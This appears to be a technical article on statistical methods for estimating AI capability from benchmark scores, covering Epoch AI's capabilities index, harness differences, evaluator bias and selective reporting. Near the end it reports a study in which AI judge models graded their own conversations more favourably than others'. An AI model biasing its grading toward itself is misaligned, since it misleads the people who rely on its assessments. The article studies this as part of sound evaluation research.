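The table also shows that two benchmarks with the same difficulty value aren't necessarily equally hard for a given AI model. A model with a capability of 140 scores lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while a model at 150 scores higher on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability may therefore look sudden on ARC-AGI and gradual on WeirdML.

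The difficulty of a new benchmark that every AI model fails is hard to estimate. If the best model has a capability of 150 and scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 169 with a slope like ARC-AGI's and about 199 with a slope like WeirdML's. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this sort of reason, since most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve.

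### Floors and ceilings

The equation lets scores range from 0% to 100%, and many benchmarks don't. An AI model that guesses at random gets 25% on a test with four options. At the other end, a perfect AI model loses points wherever the answer key is wrong. Psychologists add both limits to the curve:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

With a floor $c$ of 25% and a ceiling $d$ of 95%, a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of success.

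Epoch AI keeps the simpler curve and changes the scores instead. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score counts as 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

After correcting for guessing, a score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest achievable score on those tiers is 57%, and a score of 40% becomes 70%. Without the correction for errors, the estimated capability of an AI model that solved every sound problem would be only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty.

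Rescaling is less suitable near the floor. Yi-34B-Chat, which scored 15% on GPQA Diamond because its answers were badly formatted, would get a rescaled score of −13%, which the fit has to treat as almost zero. Chance also affects scores there more than the fit allows for. An AI model that guesses on all 198 GPQA questions has a standard error of three points, or four after rescaling. For a benchmark with a typical amount of noise, the current ECI assumes an error of only about two points when the true rescaled score is 1%. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, avoids this by building the guessing floor into the curve. The rebuild does not include ceilings yet. The paper lists them as further work because, without them, a benchmark whose scores stay below 100% can look extremely difficult.

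Both corrections require knowing the limits on a benchmark's scores. Undiscovered errors in the answer key also create a ceiling, and every strong AI model that reaches it will look a little weaker than it is.

### The 2025 fit: least squares

The version of the statistical model that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes separate indices for mathematics and software that still use this method, gives the quantity to minimise:

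$$\sum_{n}(\text{predicted}_n - \text{observed}_n)^2 + \frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\left(\sum_b(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2) + \sum_m C_m^2\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of AI models and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The first part adds up the squared errors. The second is a small penalty on large values, called regularisation. With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, giving an AI model a capability of 2 adds about as much to the total as missing one score by four percentage points. Epoch AI includes the penalty to make the fitting more efficient, but it also keeps the estimates finite. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so without a penalty the best capability estimate for an AI model with perfect scores would be infinite.

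The fit takes a few seconds. It explains about 86% of the variation in the scores, with a typical error of ten percentage points, which is large compared with the sampling error on most benchmarks. Some of that error probably comes from differences in harness, and some from AI models being better at some subjects than others.

Least squares gives a five-point error the same weight on a noisy benchmark as on a reliable one, and the same weight near 50% as near 98%. It also has no built-in measure of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues drew their error bars by changing one AI model's capability until the total error rose by 5%. These bars show how sensitive the fit is to changes in that capability, but they don't give a range with a stated probability of containing the true value.

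They also tried replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted slightly better, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. This is reassuring about the middle of the range, where the shapes are similar, but they differ near the ends. On the logistic curve, going from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times as much capability as going from 50% to 55%, while on the line it takes the same amount. The choice barely affects the ranking of AI models, but it does affect the size of the gaps between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the same objection to treating steps on the ECI as equal, comparing them to points of IQ.

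### The current fit: a distribution for every unknown

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every unknown. The equation for the expected score is unchanged. What is new is a description of how actual scores scatter around it. The fit uses a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

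$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise, the typical error when the expected score is 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the typical error is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. An AI model that scores 85% where the fit expected 99% is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the estimate, while 36% instead of 50% is much less surprising. Least squares would treat the two misses as equal.

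The formula has the same form as the standard error for a test of $N$ questions, with $N = 1/(4\sigma_b^2)$. A benchmark with noise of 0.1 counts as if it had 25 questions, however many it really has, and one with noise of 0.05 as if it had 100. Letting $\sigma_b$ differ between benchmarks therefore gives more weight to those whose scores agree with the rest. This usually makes sense, but it also reduces the weight of a benchmark that measures a real ability the others miss.

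A Bayesian fit needs starting assumptions, or priors. Here, capabilities and difficulties are equally likely to fall anywhere in a very wide range, so the prior doesn't pull them towards zero as the old penalty did. The slopes come from a common distribution whose width is estimated from the data, and the noise levels are treated the same way. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope close to the usual one unless those scores are strong evidence for a different slope, much as a pollster with one poll gets a small house effect in the Italian study. The prior also makes every slope positive, so a more capable AI model is expected to do better on every benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting particular AI models do better or worse on particular questions than their overall ability implies.

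The published ECI value is the average over thousands of plausible sets of values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval accounts for how capability, difficulty and slope depend on one another. If a benchmark is harder than it seemed, every AI model that did well on it is more capable than it seemed, so the models' capability estimates rise together.

The scores alone don't fix the zero or the unit of the scale, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every set. Ho and colleagues instead gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Using two familiar AI models makes the numbers easier to read, but those two models then have no intervals of their own. Their scores are as noisy as those of other models, and that uncertainty goes into the other models' intervals. Epoch AI warns that an AI model's ECI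 may shift slightly when new data is added, even if nobody has tested that model again, because the fit estimates everything jointly.

An AI model now needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to get a capability estimate. The 2025 paper required only four scores of any size. Under that rule, a model that scored 98% on five easy benchmarks would have qualified, even though those scores would fit almost any high capability. It does not qualify under the new rule. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 and 1.

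Epoch AI has also changed how it treats settings. The 2025 data gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a value of 142.5 when it could reason at length before answering and 138.1 when it couldn't, a difference of more than a fifth of the distance between the two anchors. On the mock AIME, its scores were 78% and 36%. Epoch AI now keeps only a model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, because it aims to measure the upper end of what the model can do. The Policy Lab's rebuild treats every level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker, which is one reason its values differ from Epoch AI's.

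### What benchmark averages leave out

Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because many evaluators don't publish results for individual questions. This let them include far more benchmarks, which is necessary for estimating a long trend. The current fit covers 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 mentioned earlier. Studies that use results for individual questions usually cover fewer than a dozen benchmarks.

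One drawback is that a benchmark's weight doesn't depend on how much information it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count twice, even though no AI model had answered any new questions. Suppose one benchmark implies a capability score of 140 for an AI model and another, equally informative, implies 150. The estimate is about 145. Splitting the first benchmark in two gives 140, 140 and 150, and the estimate falls to about 143.

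Allowing each benchmark its own noise level doesn't solve this. Splitting a benchmark in two raises the sampling error in each half, which should reduce each half's weight somewhat. But most of the scatter around the curve seems to come from harnesses and specialised skills, which both halves would share. The fit treats their errors as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

The question arises whenever a benchmark has parts or sequels. The current ECI includes FrontierMath's hardest tier separately from the other three, two versions of ARC-AGI, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which test computer use. These differ in difficulty, so they are not duplicates, but an AI model trained to be good at one is probably good at the other. Epoch AI prevents the most obvious double counting by including only the corrected score in the fit when an AI model has scores on both the original and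 corrected versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

Fitting a model to individual questions would give the same result however the questions were grouped into benchmarks. But MMLU has about 16,000 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198, so MMLU would supply about 80 times as many data points in a simple fit. An analyst would still have to decide how much each subject should count.

Averages can also hide how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark's questions. If half the questions have difficulty −5 and half have difficulty 5, with slopes of 1, an AI model with capability −2 scores 48% and one with capability 2 scores 52%. A large improvement in the middle of the range hardly changes the score, and a single logistic curve can't reproduce that flat stretch. Someone with the answers to individual questions could see that the benchmark combines a group of easy questions with a group of hard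 ones.

Item response models could also find wrong answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 AI models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted two curves for the chance that a model matches the official answer as its ability increases, one rising to 100% and the other falling to zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the official answer, which suggests that it is wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that the official answer was wrong for 95% of the 200 questions with the strongest signal. It did so after comparing several strong AI models' opinions, so the check isn't entirely independent of the method. Still, the examples include what looks like a clear error: an official answer stating that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

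In the same study, most of the AI models trained to rate other systems' answers agreed with the wrong keys about 38% of the time, but one agreed 78% of the time. Land and Bikel think it may have been trained on the benchmark's data or tuned too closely to it. An AI model like that can score above a ceiling calculated from the error rate, and the ECI would count the excess as capability.

Question-level fits can also greatly reduce testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted 192 AI models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and found that on several of them, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. Truong and colleagues used 50 questions per benchmark to follow AI models through training. They also replaced right-or-wrong answers with probabilities, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and modeled these with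 a beta distribution, much as Epoch AI does for whole benchmarks. In simulations, this method needed 30 to 60 times fewer test-takers to estimate the questions' properties, although the simulated probabilities had very little noise.

These fits are harder to carry out. Land and Bikel had to estimate about 80,000 unknowns, compared with 253 for Ho and colleagues, and got stable results only by estimating the abilities first and holding them fixed. The larger obstacle is that the data are scattered or unpublished. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release answers to individual questions in a common format.

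### No term for the date or the evaluator

The ECI's equations contain only an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise, so release dates play no part in the fit. If the ECI values rise steadily over time, the rise comes from the benchmark scores, because the equations assume no random walk or trend line. But the estimate for an AI model with few scores can't draw on the estimates for models released around the same time, whereas Jackman's method uses nearby days to estimate a day without polls. The Policy Lab's rebuild adds information about timing by assuming that each release in a family, such as the main GPT series, is probably better than the one before, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. This makes its estimates for sparsely tested AI models steadier, but some of the progress they show comes from the assumption.

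Item response models also treat difficulty as constant over time. If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, or a better harness becomes standard, later AI models will score higher and the fit will attribute the increase to capability.

The missing evaluator term matters only in some cases. If one group tests every AI model on a benchmark with the same weak harness, and the harness lowers all their scores in a similar way, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises and the capability estimates don't change. If different evaluators add or subtract a few points more or less at random, most of the effect goes into $\sigma_b$, and the intervals widen. But if one developer's methods raise its own AI models' scores on every benchmark, the whole gain goes into $C_m$. Raising a score from 50% to 60% corresponds to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML.

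Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering scores to report, and relies on its choice of sources to limit the resulting bias. It runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from independent leaderboards. The other 14 use scores reported by developers and are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, so the early part of the curve depends more on developers' scores than the recent part does.

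## How biased AI evaluations are

Jackman could estimate a house effect for each of five pollsters because they all measured the same thing over the same few months. Several 2026 studies of AI evaluations measure how often evaluators' scores disagree and how much a harness can change a score, but they contain little evidence on which evaluators consistently score high or low.

### How often scores disagree

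In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks, and matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark. Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Of the remaining 900 or so, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale (5 points on a test marked out of 100).

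Reuel and colleagues also give a much higher rate, 52%. In 94 of the 181 cases where two or more organisations reported the same metric for the same AI model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5%. The lower rate probably includes many cases where organisations reported different metrics, so their scores couldn't be compared. If so, the higher rate is a better guide to how often scores differ when organisations measure the same thing.

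Even a 52% rate isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators run the same AI model with identical settings on a 30-question mathematics contest, and the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 70% of the time. With 500 such questions, they would differ by that much about 11% of the time. The rate also doesn't show whether developers always get higher scores than independent testers or the scores differ at random.

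When a developer and an outside evaluator report different scores, readers can seldom tell why. Reuel and colleagues had scores from both for 180 pairings. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them. The collection process may have missed some settings that developers published, but the gap fits the general pattern of unexplained differences.

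*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) uses developers' scores for 354 versions of AI models on 148 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had run 13 of those benchmarks with its own harness. In 824 cases, Artificial Analysis and a developer had both scored the same AI model on the same benchmark. The paper uses these pairs to study how much weight repeated tests should get, not to estimate the average gap between the two sources.

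Their results contain indirect evidence that the gap between sources varies across AI models. In a version of the test with less strictly matched settings, they added Artificial Analysis's scores to the developers' and refitted an item response model. Each source's version of a benchmark had its own difficulty and slope, so a harness that lowered every score by a similar amount would have barely moved the ranking. Instead, AI models moved by 5.6 places on average.

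Part of that movement came from counting 13 benchmarks twice. But under a weighting rule that kept those benchmarks' share of the weight almost constant, the average movement was still 4.2 places. When Lin and Lin instead added four exact copies of a single benchmark, the same rule cut the movement from 1.9 places to 0.3. So most of the movement from adding real second measurements probably came from differences between the two measurements of particular AI models, some of them due to chance. Four places out of 354 is a small change, but an offset that was the same for every model could not have caused it.

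Lin and Lin dropped any score for which their sources differed by more than 5 points, so the developers' scores in this dataset also agree with one another more than published scores generally do. Like Ho and colleagues' rule of keeping only the highest score, this removes evidence needed to estimate evaluators' biases.

### How far a harness can move a score

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested 10 AI models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They compared each benchmark's documentation with its released software, then changed one setting at a time where they could. Some changes affected only the grading rule, so they could grade the same stored answers with the old and new rules and attribute the whole difference in scores to that change. Other changes, such as a new prompt, required new answers.

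They found 15 kinds of fault. The table below gives some of the largest effects.

| Benchmark | AI model | Score under one rule | Score under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, tracing security flaws to their causes | Gemma-4 | 100.0%, ignoring unreadable answers | 0.2%, counting them as wrong |
| SecEval | GPT-5.4 | 0.3%, with answers limited to 5 tokens (pieces of words) | 81.4%, with a limit of 16 |
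| RedSage-Bench | Primus-Merged | 0.3%, if the whole output must match | 80.0%, if only its beginning must match |
| RedSage-Bench | Gemma-4 | 45.7%, reading the answer from its text | 86.6%, comparing the probabilities it gives each option |
| RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | 85.9%, reading the answer from its text | 59.2%, comparing the probabilities it gives each option |

Gemma-4 got 100% on the CTI-Bench task because the software could read only two of its 1,000 answers, both of which were right, and left the other 998 out of the total. Counting those 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, which is no better a measure of what Gemma-4 knows about security, since it scored 70.9% with software that could read its answers. Ignoring unreadable answers also affected the scores of nine of the 10 AI models on a task from another benchmark, AthenaBench. Giving those answers the worst possible mark instead lowered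 the nine scores by a median of 55.9 points.

These are extreme cases, and some are easy to spot. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% on a multiple-choice test would make anyone suspect the software, and the hosting service had in fact rejected every request because the limit was below its minimum. Typical effects were often much smaller. Changing the rule for extracting an answer moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median effect across the eight affected AI models was 1.3 points. Switching between written answers and probabilities had a median effect of 2.8 points.

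This mixture of many small errors and a few enormous ones makes house effects hard to estimate. If nine of an evaluator's scores are one point too high and the tenth is 80 points too high, its average error is 8.9 points. Subtracting 8.9 from all ten would leave the nine good scores 7.9 points too low and the tenth still about 71 points too high. An analyst needs to either find the broken run or use a method that gives extreme errors little weight.

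Berriche and colleagues also ran all eight benchmarks with a common harness. Nine of the 10 AI models moved by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight, by three to seven places, while Llama-3.3 fell on seven and kept its place on the other. GPT-5.4 never moved by more than one place. Sampling different questions would rarely have reversed any of the shifts of three places or more. The common harness therefore helped some AI models much more than others, rather than just making the tests easier or harder for all of them.

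The results probably overstate the problem for benchmarks in general. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because faults are unusually visible there, and four of their 10 AI models are cybersecurity specialists, three of them small. Their common harness also involves debatable choices, such as using an AI model as the judge. But poor documentation is unlikely to be limited to cybersecurity. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the eight benchmarks' 72 settings.

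Scores can move this much even when nothing is broken. Tau2-Bench tests how well an AI model helps a user, who is played by another AI model. Artificial Analysis used a Qwen model as the user, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 and reports that this choice alone moves a score by up to 23.7 points. MiniMax found about as large a gap on the original tau-bench between two ways of connecting to its AI model. Neither choice of user is a mistake, but scores obtained with different users aren't comparable.

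### Copied scores

A technical report usually compares a new AI model with its rivals. The developer can test all of them on one harness, or test only its own and take the other scores from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) checked how often developers test them all, using a random sample of 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports on open AI models. Two AI models from different companies answered the same questions about each report, supporting each answer with a quotation, and a third settled disagreements. Developers had rerun the rival AI models under one setup in only eight of the 40 reports.

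The *Rufus-Air* developers filled six columns of their main results table with other people's measurements. They generally took each AI model's score from its own developer's report. If there was none, they looked in other reports and on leaderboards, and preferred sources that had tested several AI models with one harness. They left out scores reported without the benchmark version. The work is careful, and their explanation of it lets readers see which comparisons mix harnesses, but the scores in the table still reflect the differences between harnesses.

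Copying scores also creates false agreement. Suppose developer A reports 80% for its own AI model, where a neutral harness would give 74%, and developer B copies the 80% into its own report. If someone collects both reports and labels the second score as B's measurement, the 80% looks well confirmed, and A and B appear to have the same house effect. But only A ran the test, and the six-point error is A's. Anyone estimating house effects has to trace each score to the evaluator who ran the test.

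### What a single house effect can absorb

The differences between evaluators come from at least four sources. The table below uses invented numbers to show how each source alone would affect a developer's tests of its own AI model and a rival's on two benchmarks. The entries are errors in points. The house effect is their average, and the last column lists the errors that remain after subtracting it, in the same order.

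| Source of error | Own, test 1 | Own, test 2 | Rival, test 1 | Rival, test 2 | House effect | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady evaluator offset | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Offset for the developer's own AI models | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2, +2, −2, −2 |
| Offset for one benchmark and harness | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 | +2 | +2, −2, +2, −2 |
| Noise between runs | +4 | −4 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +4, −4, −2, +2 |

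Only the steady offset disappears. Jackman's pollsters had this kind of error, but there is little evidence that AI evaluators do. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found close agreement in most cases, so any steady offset on that benchmark is probably small.

When a developer favours its own AI models, subtracting a house effect doesn't change the most important comparison, which is between its models and its rivals'. In the table, the developer's AI model gains four points on its rival both before and after the correction. The bias needn't be dishonest. OpenAI knew which settings let its AI model keep its reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3, and an outside evaluator might well not have used them. Such advantages are probably largest on tests of AI agents, where scores depend more on the harness. Independent checks are also relatively scarce for these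 tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks came only from the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The best-documented differences are specific to a particular benchmark and harness, like the choice of simulated user in Tau2-Bench. Giving each evaluator a separate offset on each benchmark would correct for them if they affected every AI model about equally, although estimating so many offsets would take much more overlap between evaluators. But on RedSage-Bench, comparing probabilities instead of reading the written answer raised Gemma-4's score by 41 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 27, so no single offset for that harness would be right for both.

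Noise between runs has no constant component that can be subtracted. Some of it is chance, which matters most when two AI models have similar scores. Lin and Lin compared pairs of AI models that both got at least 171 of 180 answers right on mathematics contests, with one ahead by a single answer. In another batch of answers to the same questions, the order reversed in eight of 32 comparisons.

Repeated runs can also vary by more than chance explains. If an AI model answers each question independently and averages 60% on 500 questions, its standard error is about 2.2 points. Chance alone can't give repeated runs a standard deviation larger than that, and it usually gives a smaller one, because the standard error also includes variation from the choice of questions. Ten runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points would typically span almost seven points from lowest to highest. The spread of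 up to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks could therefore be due to chance alone. But a standard deviation of four points would mean that something had affected many answers in the same run, such as a fault at the hosting company or a change in the AI model that grades the answers.

Running a test many times in one afternoon averages out ordinary chance, but not a host fault that affects every run that day. Spreading the runs over several days and hosts would help with both. A statistical model can only allow for the excess noise by widening its intervals.

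### Scores that nobody published

House effects are errors in published scores. A developer can also make its model look better by leaving out weak scores.

An item response model can handle missing scores when evaluators skip a test because the result is predictable, as with GPT-2 on FrontierMath, since those gaps depend only on the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Its estimates become biased when publication depends on whether a score was better or worse than expected. Suppose an AI model should score 60% on each of five equally hard benchmarks, and actually scores 54%, 57%, 60%, 63% and 66%. If the developer publishes only the best three, they average 63%, and readers can't tell from those scores that the true average is lower.

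If developers were always equally selective about which benchmarks they report, AI models from every year would look too good by a similar amount, and the estimated trend would still be about right. But developers now have more benchmarks to choose from. Suppose scores typically fall five points above or below their expected value. Publishing the best three of five inflates the average by about 2.8 points, and publishing the best three of 20 inflates it by about 7.3. Switching from the first practice to the second would add about 4.5 points of apparent progress even if AI hadn't improved.

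Lin and Lin tested how much selective reporting can distort a ranking. They used an old, almost complete table of scores for 30 AI systems on 143 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, so they knew the scores they were hiding. In some trials they hid scores at random. In others they favoured high scores, giving each score a weight of

$$e^{\beta z}$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations the score is above the average for its task. With $\beta = 2$, a score one standard deviation above average gets 7.4 times the weight of an average one. For each task, they kept the same number of scores in the selective trials as in the random ones. They then refitted the statistical model and measured how many places each AI system had moved from its position in the full ranking.

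| Share of scores kept | Random | Favouring high scores ($\beta = 2$) | Favouring low scores ($\beta = -2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 places | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 places | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 1.3 places | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Selectively keeping three quarters of the scores distorted the ranking almost as much as keeping a random quarter. The selected scores were also slightly worse than the random quarter for predicting how the AI systems would do on other tasks. So a large collection of published scores may be less informative than a much smaller one from an evaluator who tests everything on a fixed list.

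The experiment measures how sensitive a ranking is to selective reporting, not how selectively developers report. Its rule favours scores that are high compared with other AI systems' scores, so weak systems lose more of their scores than strong ones do. This differs slightly from the rule that does most harm in theory, and a real developer may instead publish whatever looks best for its own AI model. The 30 systems also come from only three families, all several years old.

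The pattern of missing scores can also make ability estimates worse, even when no scores were left out because of their values. Lin and Lin removed scores from the BIG-bench table to match the pattern of missing scores in developers' reports, regardless of their values. The correlation between estimated ability and scores on other tasks fell from 0.23 to 0.08. So if estimates based on developers' published scores predict other scores poorly, that doesn't prove the developers hid anything.

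### Correcting for missing scores

Economists have a standard method for data that are missing for reasons related to their values. For instance, a bank has repayment data only for people it lent to, and its loan officers may have turned others down for reasons that the bank never recorded. In 1979 James Heckman proposed estimating two equations together, one for whether an outcome appears in the data and one for the outcome itself. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) applied the method to published benchmark scores.

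For AI models of the same capability on the same benchmark, the method gives

$$\text{average published score} = \text{average of all scores} + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the part of a score that capability and difficulty don't explain, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that part and the unrecorded reasons for publishing. If developers tend to publish unexpectedly good scores, $\rho$ is positive. $\lambda$ depends on how often developers publish. If the unexplained parts follow a bell curve, $\lambda$ is 0.2 when developers publish 90% of scores, 0.8 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 10$ points, published scores would be about 1, 4 and 9 points too high in those three cases. The correction is largest for rarely published scores because a developer that rarely publishes probably does so when its result is unusually good.

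To estimate $\rho$, the analyst needs something that affects whether a score is published but not how high it is. Suppose 90% of papers at a conference with a generous page limit include a particular benchmark result, compared with 50% at a conference with a strict limit. The AI models in both sets of papers are equally capable, but the published scores average 61% at the first conference and 64% at the second. A page limit can't make an AI model better at a test, so the three-point gap has to come from selection. The two values of $\lambda$ differ by 0.6, so $\rho\sigma$ is about 5 points. Subtracting the bias of 1 point from the first average and 4 points from the second gives 60% for both.

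Without something like the page limit, the analyst can predict publication only from the AI model's capability and the benchmark, which also affect the score. If more capable AI models have higher published scores and their scores are published more often, the relationship between capability and published scores combines a real difference with a change in selection bias. The analyst can then separate the two only by relying on the exact curve that $\lambda$ follows. That curve comes from the bell-curve assumption and is nearly straight over much of its range, so a small departure from the assumption can change the answer completely.

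Howe showed this with simulated data in which the true $\rho$ was 0.9. With a variable that affected only selection, 90% intervals for the cases least likely to appear contained 88.9% of outcomes, and the average error was close to zero. Without that variable, the same version of the method had an average error of about one and a half times $\sigma$, and its intervals contained only 40.3% of outcomes. Giving rarely observed cases more weight didn't solve the problem, even when Howe used the true probabilities of selection, because the rare cases that do appear are the most misleading.

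Howe then used results from Papers with Code, a public collection of scores from research papers. For each type of task, the data covered the eight datasets that papers reported most often. The equations for publication and for the score used the same inputs, the dataset and the method's performance on the other datasets, so the model had no variable that affected only publication.

In eight of the 13 fits, the estimated $\rho$ reached 1 or −1, which would mean that the unrecorded reasons for publishing were perfectly correlated with the unexplained part of the score. That is very hard to believe. An estimate at the edge of the allowed range usually means that the data can't determine $\rho$. The other estimates included 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets, which would mean that researchers publish unexpectedly good results, and −0.90 for machine translation, which would mean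 that they publish unexpectedly bad ones. Howe treats the exercise as a warning and not as an estimate of selective reporting.

Howe suggests page limits and the release dates of datasets as variables that might help. Neither is ideal for the largest AI developers. Page limits hardly constrain them, because they can announce models in documents of any length. Release dates do affect which results they publish, since a developer can't include a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. But an older benchmark is also more likely to have leaked into training data, so its age may raise the score as well as the chance of publication.

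Measuring the missing scores is more promising. Artificial Analysis's own table, which Lin and Lin also used, has 64% of its cells filled, compared with 10% for the developers' scores. An analyst could take the benchmarks that appear in both and check whether AI models do worse than their capability predicts on the ones their developers didn't report. This would estimate selective reporting on those benchmarks without relying on the shape of a bell curve, but it wouldn't work for tests that only developers run.

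## Joining the two: a model with evaluators, benchmarks and time

Poll-pooling models estimate a bias for each pollster, and item response models estimate a difficulty for each test. Both are additive terms, so one statistical model can include both. Researchers have used each part of the equations below, but no published study of AI benchmarks appears to fit all the parts at once.

### The combined equation

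Adding a house effect to the ECI's equation gives

$$\text{expected score}(m,b,e) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m + h_e - D_b]\big)$$

where $e$ is the evaluator who ran the test. If $h_e$ is positive, AI models look more capable than they are when that evaluator tests them. The house effect is in units of capability, not percentage points, so its effect on a score depends on the benchmark. The table below shows the expected scores of an AI model with a capability of 150 on benchmarks with a slope of 0.1.

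| Benchmark difficulty | No house effect | House effect of +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | 96% |
| 145 | 62% | 69% |
| 180 | 5% | 6% |

An evaluator with a better harness gains seven points on the middle benchmark and about one on the other two. This pattern is plausible if the harness helps with problems slightly beyond the AI model's reach, for instance by letting it keep notes. It doesn't fit a grader that rejects one right answer in ten because of its format, which would lower 95% to 86% and 62% to 56%. Matching the first drop would require a house effect of −12, while matching the second would require −2.6. A faulty grader is better modeled as a ceiling on the benchmark's scores.

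A second equation describes how capability relates to time:

$$C_m = f(t_m) + \delta_k + u_m$$

Here $f(t_m)$ is the frontier trend on the release date of AI model $m$, $\delta_k$ is the usual distance of developer $k$'s AI models from that trend, and $u_m$ is the remaining deviation specific to AI model $m$. Most AI models released on a given date are weaker than the best, often because they are meant to be cheap. To make $f$ follow the frontier rather than the average release, the analyst has to let most of the deviations be negative or fit the trend only to each developer's strongest AI models.

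Ho and colleagues estimated capability first and then drew the trend. They found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, on the scale that puts GPT-5 at 2.65. Including the trend in the fit helps with AI models that have few scores. Suppose the trend and the developer's record predict a capability of 150 for an AI model, and AI models typically deviate from such predictions by 4 points. Suppose also that the estimate from the AI model's own scores is 158. If that estimate has a standard error of 4, the combined estimate is 154. If the standard error is 1, the combined estimate is 157.5.

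Assuming a trend over time makes a real jump look smaller until more scores arrive. A straight line would be especially risky for anyone asking whether progress has sped up, because it would pull estimates for new AI models with few scores back towards the old rate. Jackman's random walk, with an added upward drift, would let the rate change.

### When developers test their own AI models

A developer that gets unusually good results from its own AI models needs a separate term:

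$$\text{expected score}(m,b,e) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m + h_e + g_e z_{me} - D_b]\big)$$

The indicator $z_{me}$ is 1 when evaluator $e$ developed AI model $m$, and 0 otherwise. If $g_e$ is 4 and $h_e$ is zero, the developer's own tests would give its AI model 71% on the middle benchmark and an equally capable rival 62%. The developer offset $\delta_k$ also raises the scores of the developer's AI models, both in its own tests and in those of outside evaluators. Separating $g_e$ from $\delta_k$ therefore requires outside tests.

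The best evidence on such terms comes from AI models that grade answers, not from companies. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 AI models grade their own and one another's conversations. The average mark each judge gave ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, a slightly wider range than that of the average marks the models received. With each judge's leniency and each model's ability subtracted, all 11 still favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The excess was 0.5 points for one model and 12.9 for the weakest. If developers differ as much, a single own-model term would be wrong for most of them, so each needs its own $g_e$.

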